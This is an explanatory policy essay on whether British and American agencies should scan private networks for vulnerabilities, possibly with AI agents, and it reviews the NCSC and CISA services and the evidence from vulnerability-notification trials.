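# Should the State Scan Private Networks with AI on Their Owners' Behalf?

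## What does it mean for the state to scan a private network?

Vulnerability scanning is the automated search for weaknesses in computer systems. A scanning program sends requests to many machines, records the replies and compares them with a list of known flaws. Companies scan their own systems or pay a supplier to do it. Governments also scan systems they neither own nor run, and warn the owners about what they find. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) scans internet-accessible systems across the United Kingdom, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs the best-known American service.

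Most of this scanning looks only at what a system shows any visitor. AI agents, which are models that plan and carry out a series of actions with software tools, can also test whether a weakness lets an intruder in, and sometimes repair it. Britain has begun a national programme of this kind, which the NCSC's *Cyber Shield* (2026) describes as building "agentic detection, analysis and response". A judgement about state scanning therefore depends on what the state does and whose permission it has.

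In an invented but ordinary case, a small water company employs one person to look after its computers. Its engineers and an outside contractor need to reach the pumps at night without driving to them, so the company has a remote-access device, a box on the internet that checks a username and password before letting the user into the company's internal network. This follows official advice quoted in Security Affairs' *CISA Warns Water Utilities*, in which CISA urges operators to route remote access through a gateway, firewall or similar device (usually a VPN, or virtual private network) instead of connecting directly to the machinery. But the company bought its gateway years ago, and the gateway's software is several versions behind.

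Attacks on water companies are common enough for this to matter. According to the FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), utilities in at least seven US states reported incidents in the last days of July 2026. The attackers reached the small industrial computers that run pumps and valves, then changed their addresses and passwords so that staff lost sight or control of the equipment. Some utilities lost water pressure and some had flooding. In an alert the same week, CISA (2026) reported that the attacks had also led to boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation. Those utilities had put their controllers directly on the internet, a more basic mistake than the invented company's. But in CISA's *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026), CISA, the FBI and the NCSC warned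 that state-backed groups also use old gateways to get into the newer systems behind them.

### Flaws, patches and the time between them

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker can use to get in, take data or cause damage. For example, a mistake in the gateway's login page might let a specially written request get past the password. When the flaw becomes public, it receives a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number made up of a year and a serial number, such as CVE-2026-26980. The CVE Program's *About CVE* explains that each flaw has one record so that everyone working on it knows they are discussing the same issue. Assigning a number does not fix the flaw, and NIST, the US standards institute, points out that the organisations that assign the numbers do not help with patching.

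The gateway's maker fixes the mistake by issuing a patch, a new version of the software, which the water company has to install. A device reaches "end of support" when its maker stops looking for defects and sending updates. If the company's gateway had reached that point, the only real remedies would be to replace it or unplug it.

Publishing a patch helps attackers as well as owners. By comparing the old software with the new, an attacker can see what the maker changed and work back to the mistake. The company is safe only if it installs the patch before somebody uses the flaw against it. Estimates of how soon attackers use a flaw differ widely, mostly because analysts count different things. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, the yearly report of Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, estimates that the first attack in 2025 came a mean of seven days before the patch. Pogorelec (2026),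 in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, reports figures from the security firm Rapid7 showing that high-severity flaws were exploited an average of three days after disclosure in the third quarter of 2026. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, looked at all 495 flaws that the firm VulnCheck newly listed as exploited in the first half of 2026 and found a median of 80 days, down from 120 in 2025.

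These figures are compatible. A few flaws that attackers used in secret for months can pull a mean below zero, while VulnCheck's list includes older flaws whose exploitation was discovered only recently. Rapid7's sample is closest to the water company's problem, because 34 of its 43 flaws needed neither a login nor any action by a user, and flaws of that kind are the most dangerous for a device that faces the internet. In Garrity's data, attackers were already using about 23% of the 495 flaws on or before the day of publication, too early for a scan for known flaws to warn anyone in time. The number of newly exploited flaws in the same data was only about 1.4% of the number newly published. Most published flaws never appear in a recorded attack, so a scanner that reports every one of them will overwhelm the company's single technician with warnings.

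AI may be shortening the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation. Laurente-Ticong (2026), in *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits*, describes an AI framework, discovered by Google, that analyses patches to generate attacks. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, relays a developer's account of using AI agents to find an exploitable flaw well before the public patch, after learning only roughly what it concerned. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reports a measurable effect on the pace of exploitation. Counts of actual attacks show less change. Garrity found that about 200 flaws were exploited within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, much as in earlier half-years, and only 8% of the threat reports that Rapid7 tracked mentioned AI as a working part of an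 attack. The interval was already short before AI had much effect on it. In June 2026 CISA (2026) ordered US federal agencies to rank their repairs by risk, partly because AI might leave less time, and CyberScoop reports that they must fix the most dangerous flaws within three days. A company with one technician will rarely manage that, and the NCSC's *Vulnerability scanning tools and services*, a guide for organisations that scan themselves, recommends a scan at least once a month.

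### Five steps inward

The lightest step is a version check. The agency's scanner connects to the gateway's public address and requests the login page, as a browser would. The page that comes back includes text such as "version X". If version X has a known flaw and version Y does not, the agency can infer that the gateway is vulnerable, and it can repeat the request to see when the company moves to Y. The NCSC describes its own national scanning in these terms. It stores the full reply with the time and the addresses involved, tries to collect as little as possible, and labels its requests with its name so that administrators can trace them. The inference can fail because the page may not show a version, or the maker may have repaired the flaw without changing the number.

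A login check instead sends a username and password, usually the manufacturer's default pair or one of a few common guesses, and the gateway either refuses them or opens a session. This finds a danger that a version check misses, because anyone who has read the manual can log in to a fully patched gateway that still has its factory password. But a correct guess puts the scanner inside somebody else's account, and computer misuse law exists largely to control that kind of access. Wrong guesses can also lock out the company's engineer, since many devices lock an account after several failures.

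In an exploit test, the scanner makes limited use of the flaw itself. It might send the request that gets past the gateway's password, ask for one harmless piece of information that only a logged-in user could see, and then stop. If the information comes back, the weakness is real, and the company's technician has one proven problem to deal with instead of a list of possible ones. The line between an exploit test and a version check is blurred, because many ordinary scanners also send what the NCSC calls safe test messages, which probe for a flaw without using it. Testing may crash an old device. The NCSC considers scanners very unlikely to disrupt a service, but it suggests trying them first on a spare copy of any critical system, and it lets owners leave fragile machines out for a short time. The water company has one gateway and no spare, and an agency testing from outside would not know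 either fact.

An internal scan has to run from the company's side of the gateway. According to the NCSC's guide, the company usually either installs a small program that connects to the scanner's servers for instructions or changes its firewall to admit the scanner. Often it also supplies a username and password. The scan reveals much more than is visible from the internet, including missing patches on office computers, weak passwords, and services that staff can reach but should not. The guide warns that any such opening adds risk, because the company now has to trust whoever runs the scanner.

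With automatic repair, the agency installs the patch, alters a setting or switches off the vulnerable login page, then scans again to confirm that the weakness has gone. Strictly speaking, this is remediation, not scanning, but an AI agent that can find and prove a flaw can often fix it too, so the two are now offered together. However, a patch may restart the gateway while an engineer is using it to open a valve, or may not work with the contractor's old software.

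The steps are ordered by how far the agency reaches into somebody else's system, which does not always match the risk of damage. An internal scan that the company has planned for may be safer than an unannounced exploit test on a fragile device.

"Private network" can mean the edge, where anyone on the internet can already send a request, or the inside, which only someone with a way in can reach. At the edge, the hard questions are about numbers and secrecy, because the state sends millions of owners requests they didn't ask for and ends up with a national list of weak points. On the inside, they are about trust, because a scanner may come across customer records, staff accounts and pump controls. Version checks stay at the edge, and internal scans take place inside. Login checks and exploit tests start at the edge and cross to the inside when they succeed.

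### Three forms of permission

Under opt-in, the agency scans only those who ask. The water company fills in a form, lists its addresses and agrees to certain tests. Its permission is clear, but the companies that most need a scan may never hear of the service. A company also cannot list equipment it does not know about. CISA's July alert mentioned cellular modems that operators, vendors or installers had attached to water systems without recording them. eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Target Over 100 U.S. Water Systems in a Single Month* adds that a utility cannot secure a controller it does not know is exposed.

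Under opt-out, the agency scans everyone except those who object. The NCSC's national scan works this way, and owners who want to be left out email a list of addresses. Coverage is close to complete, but most owners never made a choice. If the water company doesn't object, it may be content with the scan, or its technician may never have heard of it. Silence is easier to accept as consent when the agency sends a request that any visitor could send than when it tries passwords.

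The third form is a legal power to scan without the owner's consent. A statute might allow an agency to scan even if the owner objects, or require the owner to give the scanner access. CISA's June directive takes the second approach by requiring federal agencies to keep open the access that CISA's scanners use. It binds only government bodies, and imposing the same duty on a private water company would be a much larger step.

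All three forms assume it is clear who the owner is. If the contractor bought and installed the water company's gateway and kept the administrator's password, the company's signature may not be enough.

The five steps and the three forms of permission together give fifteen cells. Each describes something that could happen to the water company.

| Step | Opt-in | Opt-out | Legal power without consent |
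|---|---|---|---|
| Version check | The company signs up, and the agency reads its gateway's version number | The agency reads the version on every gateway in the country except where an owner has objected | The agency reads it even if the company objects |
| Login check | The company agrees to a few password guesses | The agency tries factory passwords on every gateway except where an owner has objected | The agency tries them even if the company objects |
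| Exploit test | The company agrees to a test at an hour it chooses | The agency uses the flaw on any vulnerable gateway except where an owner has objected | The agency uses the flaw even if the company objects |
| Internal scan | The company installs the agency's program | A supplier installs the program by default, and the company may remove it | The law obliges the company to let the scanner in |
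| Automatic repair | The company lets the agency patch, within limits it sets | The agency patches any vulnerable gateway except where an owner has objected | The agency patches the gateway, or shuts it off, against the company's wishes |

The NCSC's national scan began in the cell for version checks under opt-out, but it may not stay there. When the scanning started in 2022, Security Affairs quoted the agency as saying that it would begin with simple scans and "slowly increase the complexity". The cell for internal scans under opt-out is the strangest of the fifteen, because an agency can get inside a network whose owner has done nothing only by breaking in or going through a supplier that already has access.

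### On the owner's behalf

Governments usually present these services as help for the owner. That description is accurate only if the owner benefits from the scan, learns the result, and keeps control of the repair.

The NCSC says it scans for several reasons, including to better understand the country's vulnerability and to help system owners understand their own security. The first reason serves the state, and a scan done for that reason alone could be sensible without being on anyone's behalf. The water company benefits only when a notification reaches someone who can act on it. If the agency finds a weakness and doesn't report it, the company is no more secure, and one more party knows about the weakness.

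Automatic repair can make it harder for the owner to keep control of the repair, which is a condition of acting on its behalf. The company may want to wait until Sunday night, when its reservoirs are full and an engineer is on site. It can still be in control if it set the terms beforehand, for instance by allowing patches at certain hours and forbidding any change to the pump controllers. The agency may be right to repair the gateway over the company's objection, because the customers who would otherwise have to boil their water have interests too. But it would then be acting for the public against the owner, and would need to justify the repair on those grounds and provide the safeguards that such action requires.

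The NCSC, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), says that frontier AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". AI could make the kinds of scanning in the lower rows of the table cheap enough to apply to a whole country, and it could make it riskier for an agency to wait for permission. Which of the options in the table should the state adopt, and does AI change the answer?

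## How do the British and American services work today?

Britain and the United States already run services in several of the table's fifteen cells, mostly in the top row, which covers version checks. The two countries differ mainly in how they reach owners who have never asked for help. Britain scans everyone and hires a contractor to write to these owners, while the United States can require an internet provider to identify its customer.

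### Britain's Active Cyber Defence

The NCSC is part of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Since 2016 it has called its automated protective services Active Cyber Defence (ACD), a term that elsewhere can include hacking attackers' systems. According to *Active Cyber Defence*, its report on the programme's sixth year, the NCSC designed the first services for government bodies and later opened ACD to small businesses, schools and charities, many of which have no security staff.

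Some ACD services need no enrolment. The NCSC runs the Takedown service centrally for the benefit of government departments, and the service asks hosting companies to remove fraudulent websites. Netcraft, the internet security company contracted to do the work, reports in *A Decade of Proactive Protection* (2026) that it carried out 1.2 million takedowns in the past year. Britain's share of the world's phishing sites fell from 5.3% in June 2016 to 1.7% in December 2022. Netcraft counts the takedowns as one cause, but the NCSC says it cannot directly attribute the trend to the service.

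Owners have to sign up for other services, so the reach of these services depends on who hears about them. Mail Check, which tested whether criminals could forge an organisation's email address, had 1,530 member organisations at the end of 2021 and 2,452 a year later. Schools, colleges and universities made up most of the increase, rising from 515 to 1,258, and the NCSC credits a marketing campaign it ran with the Department for Education. The NCSC has since decided to remove Mail Check and its companion Web Check from its online platform, MyNCSC, according to Red Sift's *A guide to NCSC Mail Check and Web Check changes*.

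One ACD service already works inside networks. The NCSC's *Active Cyber Defence services* describes Host Based Capability, a program available to central government departments but not to private water companies. Departments can install it on devices used for routine official work, and it sends data to the NCSC. Analysts there look for malicious activity and tell a department when it is exposed to the most serious new flaws.

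### The national scan

Before November 2022 the NCSC relied on scanning data that it bought from commercial firms. Ian Levy, then its technical director, announced the agency's own scanner in a blog post. Rowe's *Internet scanning* reports his explanation that the bought data had reached the limit of its usefulness. One aim was to respond to shocks such as the sudden, widespread exploitation of a flaw that has no patch. TechRadar's *The UK government is scanning all of the country's internet connections* reports that Levy referred to a Microsoft Exchange vulnerability when he explained why the agency needed reliable data. An agency with its own scanner can decide which flaw to look for and start as soon as it has a safe way to do so.

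The scan covers any internet-accessible system hosted within the UK. Taken literally, that includes a foreign firm's server in a London data centre but not a British firm's website hosted in Dublin. The NCSC looks only for published flaws that are common or would have a high impact.

Scans run on a schedule from a cloud-hosted environment, using standard, publicly available network tools. The scanner first identifies the kind of service running at an address, because a test for a web server flaw is useless on a mail server. On a web server, it then looks for a version number, and the NCSC stores the page along with the reply's headers, which are lines of technical information that a browser receives but does not normally display. For other services, the NCSC stores whatever the server sends when a connection opens or after the opening exchange that the protocol requires. The scanner never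 tries a password during this process.

A server's first reply seldom contains personal data, but a badly configured page might, for example, list customers' names. If the NCSC comes across personal or sensitive information, it takes steps to remove it and to stop the scanner from capturing it again.

To an administrator, a probe from the NCSC looks much like a probe from a criminal, so the agency provides ways to tell them apart. All its connections come from one of two published addresses, 18.171.7.246 and 35.177.10.231. Looking up either address gives a single name ending in ncsc.gov.uk, and looking up that name gives the two addresses. The second lookup matters because whoever controls an address can attach a misleading name to it, but only the NCSC can decide which addresses its own name points to. The scanner also labels its web requests for convenience, but anyone can copy the label.

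Because the scanning addresses are published, an owner, or a supplier acting for one, can block them without telling anybody. The scanner will then miss a vulnerable gateway that an attacker can still see from a different address. The national results may therefore slightly understate how many systems are vulnerable.

A senior technical professional checks every probe, and the NCSC tests it in its own environment before using it on anyone else's systems. The NCSC also limits how often it runs scans, to avoid disrupting the systems it contacts. When an owner opts out, the agency promises to try to remove their addresses as soon as possible after validating the request. Validation presumably prevents people from opting out systems they don't own.

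The NCSC uses the repeated scans to track how exposed the country is to a flaw after its disclosure and how quickly owners fix it. Owners receive warnings through two other services.

### Early Warning

Early Warning is free to any organisation based in the UK. The owner opens a MyNCSC account and supplies the organisation's name, its public IP addresses and domain names, and the contacts who should receive alerts. The NCSC says this takes five minutes.

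The service works from reports of events and does not scan the member's network. The NCSC's *Early Warning* explains that the agency receives millions of these reports every day from its own sources and from public, commercial and closed ones, including some feeds that are not available elsewhere. A program compares the reports with the addresses and domains that members have registered, and emails the member when it finds a match. Suppose that a security company takes over a server that criminals used to control infected machines, and sees the water company's gateway trying to contact it. If a record of this reaches the NCSC and the water company has registered the gateway's address, the technician receives an alert. If the water company never enrolled, the service does not alert it.

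Some Early Warning alerts concern a machine that an intruder already controls, and others concern open services or known weaknesses that an intruder could use. Unlike a vulnerability scan, Early Warning can report a break-in that no version number would reveal. But it is narrower than a scan in that it matches only the addresses on the member's list, so it would miss unrecorded devices such as the modems found in American water systems.

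According to HSToday's *UK Cyber Threat Landscape 2025*, a summary of the NCSC's 2025 annual review, 13,178 organisations had enrolled and the service had issued 316,343 alerts. That is about 24 alerts per member, though a university with thousands of addresses will attract far more than a company with one gateway. Many members are schools, councils or charities, but even if all were businesses, the service would reach fewer than one in a hundred of Britain's roughly 1.4 million businesses with employees.

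Ministers are trying to raise that number. The UK government's *Government steps up action to strengthen cyber defences* sets out a Cyber Resilience Pledge, in which companies' promises include joining Early Warning and requiring their suppliers to hold Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate of basic security. The supplier requirement might do more for small firms than the promise to join Early Warning. Ministers have written to some of the country's leading companies to invite them to sign, but large companies are the most likely to have security staff already.

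### Writing to owners who never enrolled

Owners do not have to enrol in the NCSC's newest service, Proactive Notifications, which the NCSC announced as a pilot in December 2025. Netcraft runs the service, looking for vulnerable systems and writing to their owners, and reports that it began delivering it in early 2026.

According to Cyber Security News' *NCSC New Proactive Notifications Service Reports Vulnerabilities to System Owners*, the scans rely on publicly available information such as software version numbers. Netcraft describes the process as confirming a vulnerability and then reporting it, but a version check cannot always confirm one, so some owners may be warned about a weakness that no longer exists.

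Finding the owner of a vulnerable system is harder than finding the flaw. A scan yields an internet address, and public registers usually list the company that runs the network, which for a small water company would be its broadband provider. Netcraft therefore uses the contacts it has made at many hosting companies and internet providers through years of asking them to remove fraudulent sites. These firms can pass a message on, but nothing compels them to, and a message that goes through a provider's general inbox may reach the technician late or not at all.

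The recipient then has to believe the message, although an unexpected email from an unfamiliar company about a security problem is just what a fraudster would send. Rankiteo's *Netcraft*, a repost of a BleepingComputer news report, describes the precautions: the emails come from netcraft.com addresses, carry no attachments and ask for neither payment nor personal information. The pilot covers UK domains and IP addresses on networks registered in the country, but not every system or every flaw, so a company that hears nothing from Netcraft may still have security flaws. The NCSC advises organisations not to rely on the pilot alone and to join Early Warning as well.

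### CISA's Cyber Hygiene scanning

CISA is a civilian agency within the US Department of Homeland Security. Its main scanning service for outside organisations, Cyber Hygiene, is free and opt-in. Federal, state, local, tribal and territorial governments may enrol, and so may public and private organisations in critical infrastructure. That category covers sixteen sectors, including water, energy, health care, finance and food, so an American version of the invented water company would qualify.

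The company starts by emailing CISA. In a 2023 fact sheet for water utilities, CISA and the Environmental Protection Agency explained that CISA replies with a service request form and an acceptance letter. The utility signs and returns them with a list of the public addresses it wants CISA to scan. Its signature authorises the scan, whereas the British national scan runs without such authorisation. Cyber Hygiene covers only the listed addresses, so, like Early Warning, it misses equipment that the owner has forgotten.

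CISA runs two programs against the list. Nmap, a free tool, finds which addresses respond and which ports are open on each. A port is a numbered channel that a machine uses for a particular service, such as web pages or remote login. Nessus, a commercial scanner made by Tenable, compares the services it finds with a large library of known flaws, often by reading a version number and sometimes by sending a harmless test message. Both scan from the public internet, so they reach the gateway but nothing behind it.

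CISA says it rescans a machine with a critical flaw every 12 hours, one with a high-severity flaw every day, and those with medium- and low-severity flaws every four and six days. It rescans machines with no known flaws every week. If nothing responded at an address, CISA checks it again within 90 days. This schedule lets owners quickly confirm that a repair has worked, but if a contractor plugs a new device into a previously empty address, the device could go unscanned for weeks.

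Every week the company receives a report that lists flaws by severity, with the machine each one is on and how long it has been there. The underlying findings are attached as data files. When a scan finds a more urgent problem, such as a flaw that attackers are known to be using or an exposed remote-desktop service, CISA sends a separate alert without waiting for the weekly report. These alerts may be the most useful part of the service for the single technician, because the weekly list can be long and the alerts identify which problems need fixing first.

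In January 2025 CISA published an analysis of 7,791 critical-infrastructure organisations that had enrolled in its vulnerability scanning by the end of August 2024. That count is more than two years old, and enrolment may have grown since. The United States has around 50,000 community water systems alone, so even if all 7,791 organisations had been water utilities, the scanning would have covered fewer than one system in six.

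The June 2026 directive requires federal agencies to accept the scans. The others on the list, such as water companies, are scanned with the same tools but give their permission in a signed letter.

### Ransomware warnings and the subpoena

The American counterpart to Proactive Notifications, the Ransomware Vulnerability Warning Pilot, is older. Congress told CISA to set it up in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, and the agency began work on it in January 2023. Ransomware is software that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment to unlock them.

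CISA works out which flaws ransomware gangs commonly use. Since October 2023 it has marked them in its public catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, and it keeps a companion list of risky settings that have no CVE number. It looks for systems with those weaknesses using Cyber Hygiene results and other data it already holds. Databases such as Shodan and Censys record internet-facing devices and the software they report, which makes it possible to search for a flaw across the country without contacting any machine. Staff in CISA's regional offices then telephone or email the owner. The notification gives the device's make, model and address, how CISA detected the weakness, and advice on removing it. The owner has no duty to act on it.

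CISA sent the first round of notifications in early 2023, to 93 organisations whose Microsoft Exchange email servers had a flaw known as ProxyNotShell. It sent 1,754 notifications that year and recorded a repair or another protective step in just under half of the cases. Early Warning sent far more alerts, 316,343, but the two counts are not equivalent. Its alerts come from an automatic match against a member's list and can repeat, whereas an American notification often involves a person finding the right telephone number.

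CISA sometimes finds a vulnerable system but can't identify its owner. For example, it may see an industrial controller with a serious flaw at an address that belongs to a mobile phone company, which knows who the customer is but has no reason to tell CISA. Since January 2021, section 1716 of that year's National Defense Authorization Act has let CISA's director issue a subpoena, a legally binding demand for information, when four conditions are met. The director must have identified an internet-connected system with a specific vulnerability. There must be reason to believe that the vulnerability relates to critical infrastructure. The system must be of a kind commonly used for industrial, commercial, scientific or governmental purposes, which rules out home computers, personal phones and household routers. And CISA must be unable to identify the owner by other means.

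Each subpoena can cover at most 20 devices or systems. CISA can use it to obtain the customer's name, address, length and type of service, and telephone number or other subscriber identity, but not call records or payment details. If a provider refuses, the Attorney General can ask a court to enforce the demand. CISA must coordinate with the Justice Department so that its inquiries do not interfere with an investigation. It must notify the customer within seven days of learning their identity and make clear that any response is voluntary. It must destroy personal information within six months unless the person agrees otherwise.

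The subpoena compels only the provider, and only for the purpose of delivering a warning, which the water company can ignore. In effect, the subpoena solves the problem that Netcraft tackles through its industry contacts. It is more reliable, since a provider must answer, but it takes legal staff and covers only a few devices at a time.

The 2022 Act authorized the warning pilot for four years, until March 2026. The scanning and the subpoena power rest on separate provisions without that end date, so CISA can find and warn owners whether or not the pilot is still authorized.

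### Staff and money

Services that depend on telephone calls need staff, and CISA's workforce fell from about 3,400 to about 2,400 during 2025 through dismissals, buyouts, transfers and resignations. In a November 2025 memo reported by the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive, the agency's acting director put the vacancy rate at about 40% across key mission areas. The administration also asked Congress to cut CISA's budget for fiscal year 2026 by almost $500 million, roughly a sixth.

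The damage to the scanning itself is harder to establish. Nmap and Nessus need few people to keep them running, and CISA was presumably still scanning when it issued its June 2026 directive, which relies on the scans. The losses around the scanning are clearer. The technology news site Nextgov reported that CISA's threat-hunting staff lost access to Censys in spring 2025. At the end of September 2025, CISA ended its funding agreement for the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which had passed free warnings and tools to thousands of state and local governments. CISA pointed those governments to its own free services, including Cyber Hygiene. But the British schools' experience with Mail Check suggests that an opt-in service tends to grow when a familiar body recommends it, and CISA was withdrawing money from such a body.

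Services of this kind can shrink a great deal without any formal decision to close them, and CISA's related pre-ransomware notification programme shows how thin the staffing could be. Notifications start with tips from researchers and companies that an intruder has entered a network but not yet encrypted anything, so staff may have only hours to call the victim. In December 2025 Cybersecurity Dive reported that the employee who had driven the programme had left CISA after the agency ordered them to transfer to another part of the department.

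Funding gaps also weaken the American service. Before the government shutdown of October 2025, the Department of Homeland Security planned to keep 889 of CISA's 2,540 employees at work. Automated scans can continue during a shutdown, but fewer people remain to follow up on what the scans find.

By contrast, Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports £70 million in British funding for a new vulnerability centre, which the NCSC intends to build on some of its existing projects.

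### Where the services sit

| Service | Who it covers | How far it reaches | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC national scan | Internet-facing systems hosted in the UK | Version check | Opt-out |
| Early Warning | UK organisations that enrol | No scan of its own; matches incoming reports to registered addresses | Opt-in |
| Proactive Notifications | UK domains and networks, for selected flaws | Version check | Nobody asks the owner first, so closest to opt-out |
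| Host Based Capability | UK central government devices | Internal scan | Opt-in |
| Cyber Hygiene, outside the federal government | State and local governments and critical infrastructure that enrol | Version check, with some harmless test messages | Opt-in |
| Cyber Hygiene, federal agencies | US federal civilian agencies | The same | Legal power |
| Ransomware warnings | Mainly US critical infrastructure with flaws that ransomware gangs use | Version check, or a search of existing data | Opt-in for Cyber Hygiene members; otherwise nobody asks the owner first |
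| CISA subpoena | Providers' records of who owns a vulnerable system | No scan | Legal power over the provider |

The table lists no national service for login checks, exploit tests or automatic repair. The only internal scan is one that a government department installs on its own machines, so the state's help to a private company does not extend past its network gateway. An American utility can get more help by inviting CISA staff to carry out a hands-on security assessment, but each assessment covers one organisation, and they cannot reach thousands.

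The two agencies describe services that mostly run conventional tools at the edge of a network, without putting AI inside it. Nmap, Nessus and the NCSC's standard tools send prewritten requests and compare the replies with a list. They do not adapt later requests to earlier replies, which is the main thing an AI agent would add. According to Martin, the British government has begun testing frontier AI on its own networks, and the new centre and the Cyber Shield programme would take AI into the wider economy.

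## Do owners fix the weaknesses they are warned about?

A notification protects the water company only if somebody then installs the patch, changes the setting or unplugs the gateway. Many owners leave known flaws in place. *Navigating Software Vulnerabilities* (Greenstein, 2024) tracked the server software of more than 150,000 medium and large American organisations between 2000 and 2018, and found that 57% ran software with severe vulnerabilities even though secure versions were available.

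Owners also fix weaknesses without being warned, because of a scheduled update, a news story or a new machine. If an agency warns 100 owners and 50 of them repair their systems, the warning may have caused all 50 repairs or hardly any. To find out, researchers warn some vulnerable owners, chosen at random, and leave the others unwarned or warn them later. They then scan both groups, and the difference between the two repair rates is the effect of the warning.

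### Trials with a control group

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, software that many servers use to encrypt connections. It became public on 7 April 2014 and let a stranger read parts of a server's memory, including the secret keys that protect the encryption. On 24 April a team of university researchers scanned the internet and found 588,686 machines still vulnerable. They set aside the 56% that were embedded devices, such as printers and firewalls with built-in software, because owners probably could not patch many of them at the time. For most of the rest, they found 4,648 "abuse" contacts, the addresses that network operators publish for complaints.

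The researchers split these contacts at random. On 28 April they emailed the first half a list of the vulnerable machines, an explanation and a link to a recovery guide. They emailed the second half on 7 May. Within 24 hours of the first emails, 20.6% of the warned contacts had patched at least one machine on their list, against 10.8% of those not yet warned. After eight days the figures were 39.5% and 26.8%. The second half caught up after receiving its emails, and both groups levelled off at around 57%.

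The measure was generous, since a company with hundreds of vulnerable machines counted as having reacted once it had patched one. Heartbleed was also famous, and all 17 operators who answered a follow-up survey already knew about it and had begun work on it. When the researchers asked why some machines were still vulnerable, the operators mostly said that they didn't control those machines or that their own scans must have missed them. The emails were useful because they identified particular machines.

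Warnings about less famous problems were less effective. For *You've Got Vulnerability* (2016), Li, Durumeric and colleagues sent 9,918 emails to the operators of networks with one of three problems: industrial control systems exposed to the internet, missing firewall rules for IPv6 (the newer kind of internet address), and servers that attackers could use to flood other people's systems with traffic. They compared the results with a control group that got no warning, and varied the recipient, the amount of detail, the language and whether the message linked to a website. At most 18% of the systems were fixed, according to a later review, *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025). It also lists a 2017 campaign about misconfigured name servers, in which at most 20% were fixed, and a 2024 campaign about the servers behind internet-connected devices, in which 2.25% were fixed.

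In *Hey, You Have a Problem*, Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues (2016) found that delivering warnings was a major obstacle to getting weaknesses fixed. They divided more than 44,000 vulnerable websites into five equal groups. They sent reports for four groups, each by a different route: a generic email address at the website's own domain, the contact in the public register of domain names, the hosting provider, or a trusted third party. The fifth group, the control, received nothing. Only 2,064 of the 35,832 reports sent, or 5.8%, reached somebody. Owners who read the report fixed the problem about 40% of the time, but after a month 74.5% of the websites were still open to attack. The improvement over the control group was statistically significant, but the paper describes it as marginal. Since 40% of 5.8% is about 2.3%, the reports could have led to repairs on little more than two websites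 in a hundred, even if they had caused every repair among their readers.

The largest effect comes from a German trial about privacy. *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* (2020) covers 4,594 owners whose websites used Google Analytics, a tool that counts visitors, without the setting that shortens visitors' internet addresses before Google stores them. A German court had recently ruled that this broke data-protection law. The researchers wrote to most of the owners in July 2019 and a month later reminded those who had done nothing. They kept about 600 websites as a control group and checked every site four times a day. Within two months, 56.6% of the warned owners had fixed the problem, against 9.2% of the controls. About 95% of the repairs were still in place seven months later.

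In the last two trials, the sender could do more than send a warning. Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019), in *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, worked with a European internet provider whose customers had devices infected with Mirai, malicious software that takes over cameras, routers and similar equipment. They randomly assigned 123 customers to quarantine, an email or nothing. Quarantined customers could reach only 41 approved websites, and trying to visit any other site led to a page that explained the infection and how to remove it. They could release themselves by filling in a form that described what they had done about the infection.

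After 14 days, 92% of the quarantined customers were clean, against 77% of those who got an email and 74% of those who got nothing. Email had no measurable effect, though with about 40 customers in each group the trial could easily have missed a modest one. The rate among unwarned customers was high partly because Mirai does not survive a restart, so switching a camera off and on removes the infection but leaves the weakness. The researchers expected rapid reinfection, which they had seen in their laboratory. But of 97 customers whom the provider had quarantined earlier, only five reappeared in the infection data over the next five months, and the researchers could not fully explain why.

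The same group tested quarantine on vulnerable servers that attackers had not necessarily used. *Tell Me You Fixed It* (2019) covers 1,688 retail customers of an internet provider, and the results follow the same order: 87% of the quarantined customers fixed the problem, compared with 76% of those who received only an email and over half of those who heard nothing. The last figure is high largely because many of the servers appeared in the scans only briefly.

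| Trial | What the owner had to do | Warned owners who acted | Unwarned owners who acted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed, email | Patch server software | 39.5% began within 8 days | 26.8% | 12.7 points |
| German websites, letter or email | Change a setting or remove a tool | 56.6% within two months | 9.2% | 47.4 points |
| Mirai, email | Clean an infected device | 77% within 14 days | 74% | 3 points, not significant |
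| Mirai, quarantine | The same | 92% within 14 days | 74% | 18 points |
| Vulnerable home servers, email | Close or reconfigure the server | 76% | Over half | Less than 26 points |
| Vulnerable home servers, quarantine | The same | 87% | Over half | Less than 37 points |

The gap between three points and 47 is fairly easy to explain. Hardly any German owner changed the setting unprompted, the change was small, and the law supported the sender's request. With Mirai, most of the problem went away by itself, so a warning could add little.

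Patching the water company's gateway is more like the Heartbleed case, because somebody has to install new software on a machine that other people are using. But the Heartbleed trial left out firewalls and remote-access devices, the machines most like the gateway. None of these trials tested a telephone call from a national security agency, which is how CISA delivers many of its warnings.

Warnings also help less when attackers act before owners do. In the German trial, most of the owners who acted did so within seven to ten days, and only a fifth of the contacts warned about Heartbleed had begun fixing it after a day. In Rapid7's recent sample of dangerous flaws, attacks began an average of three days after disclosure. Even an effective warning would often come too late for those flaws, but it would have more time to work on the many flaws that attackers start exploiting months after disclosure.

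### The agencies' own figures

CISA's figures look better than most of the experimental ones. After sending a ransomware warning, the agency scans the device again to see whether it still appears vulnerable. *Cyber Hygiene Helps Organizations Mitigate Ransomware-Related Vulnerabilities*, by CISA officials Radesky, Kennelley and Marquardt, reports that in 2023 owners patched the device, protected it in another way or took it offline after 852 of 1,754 warnings (49%). Ten of the warnings went to water and wastewater organisations and 440 to health care.

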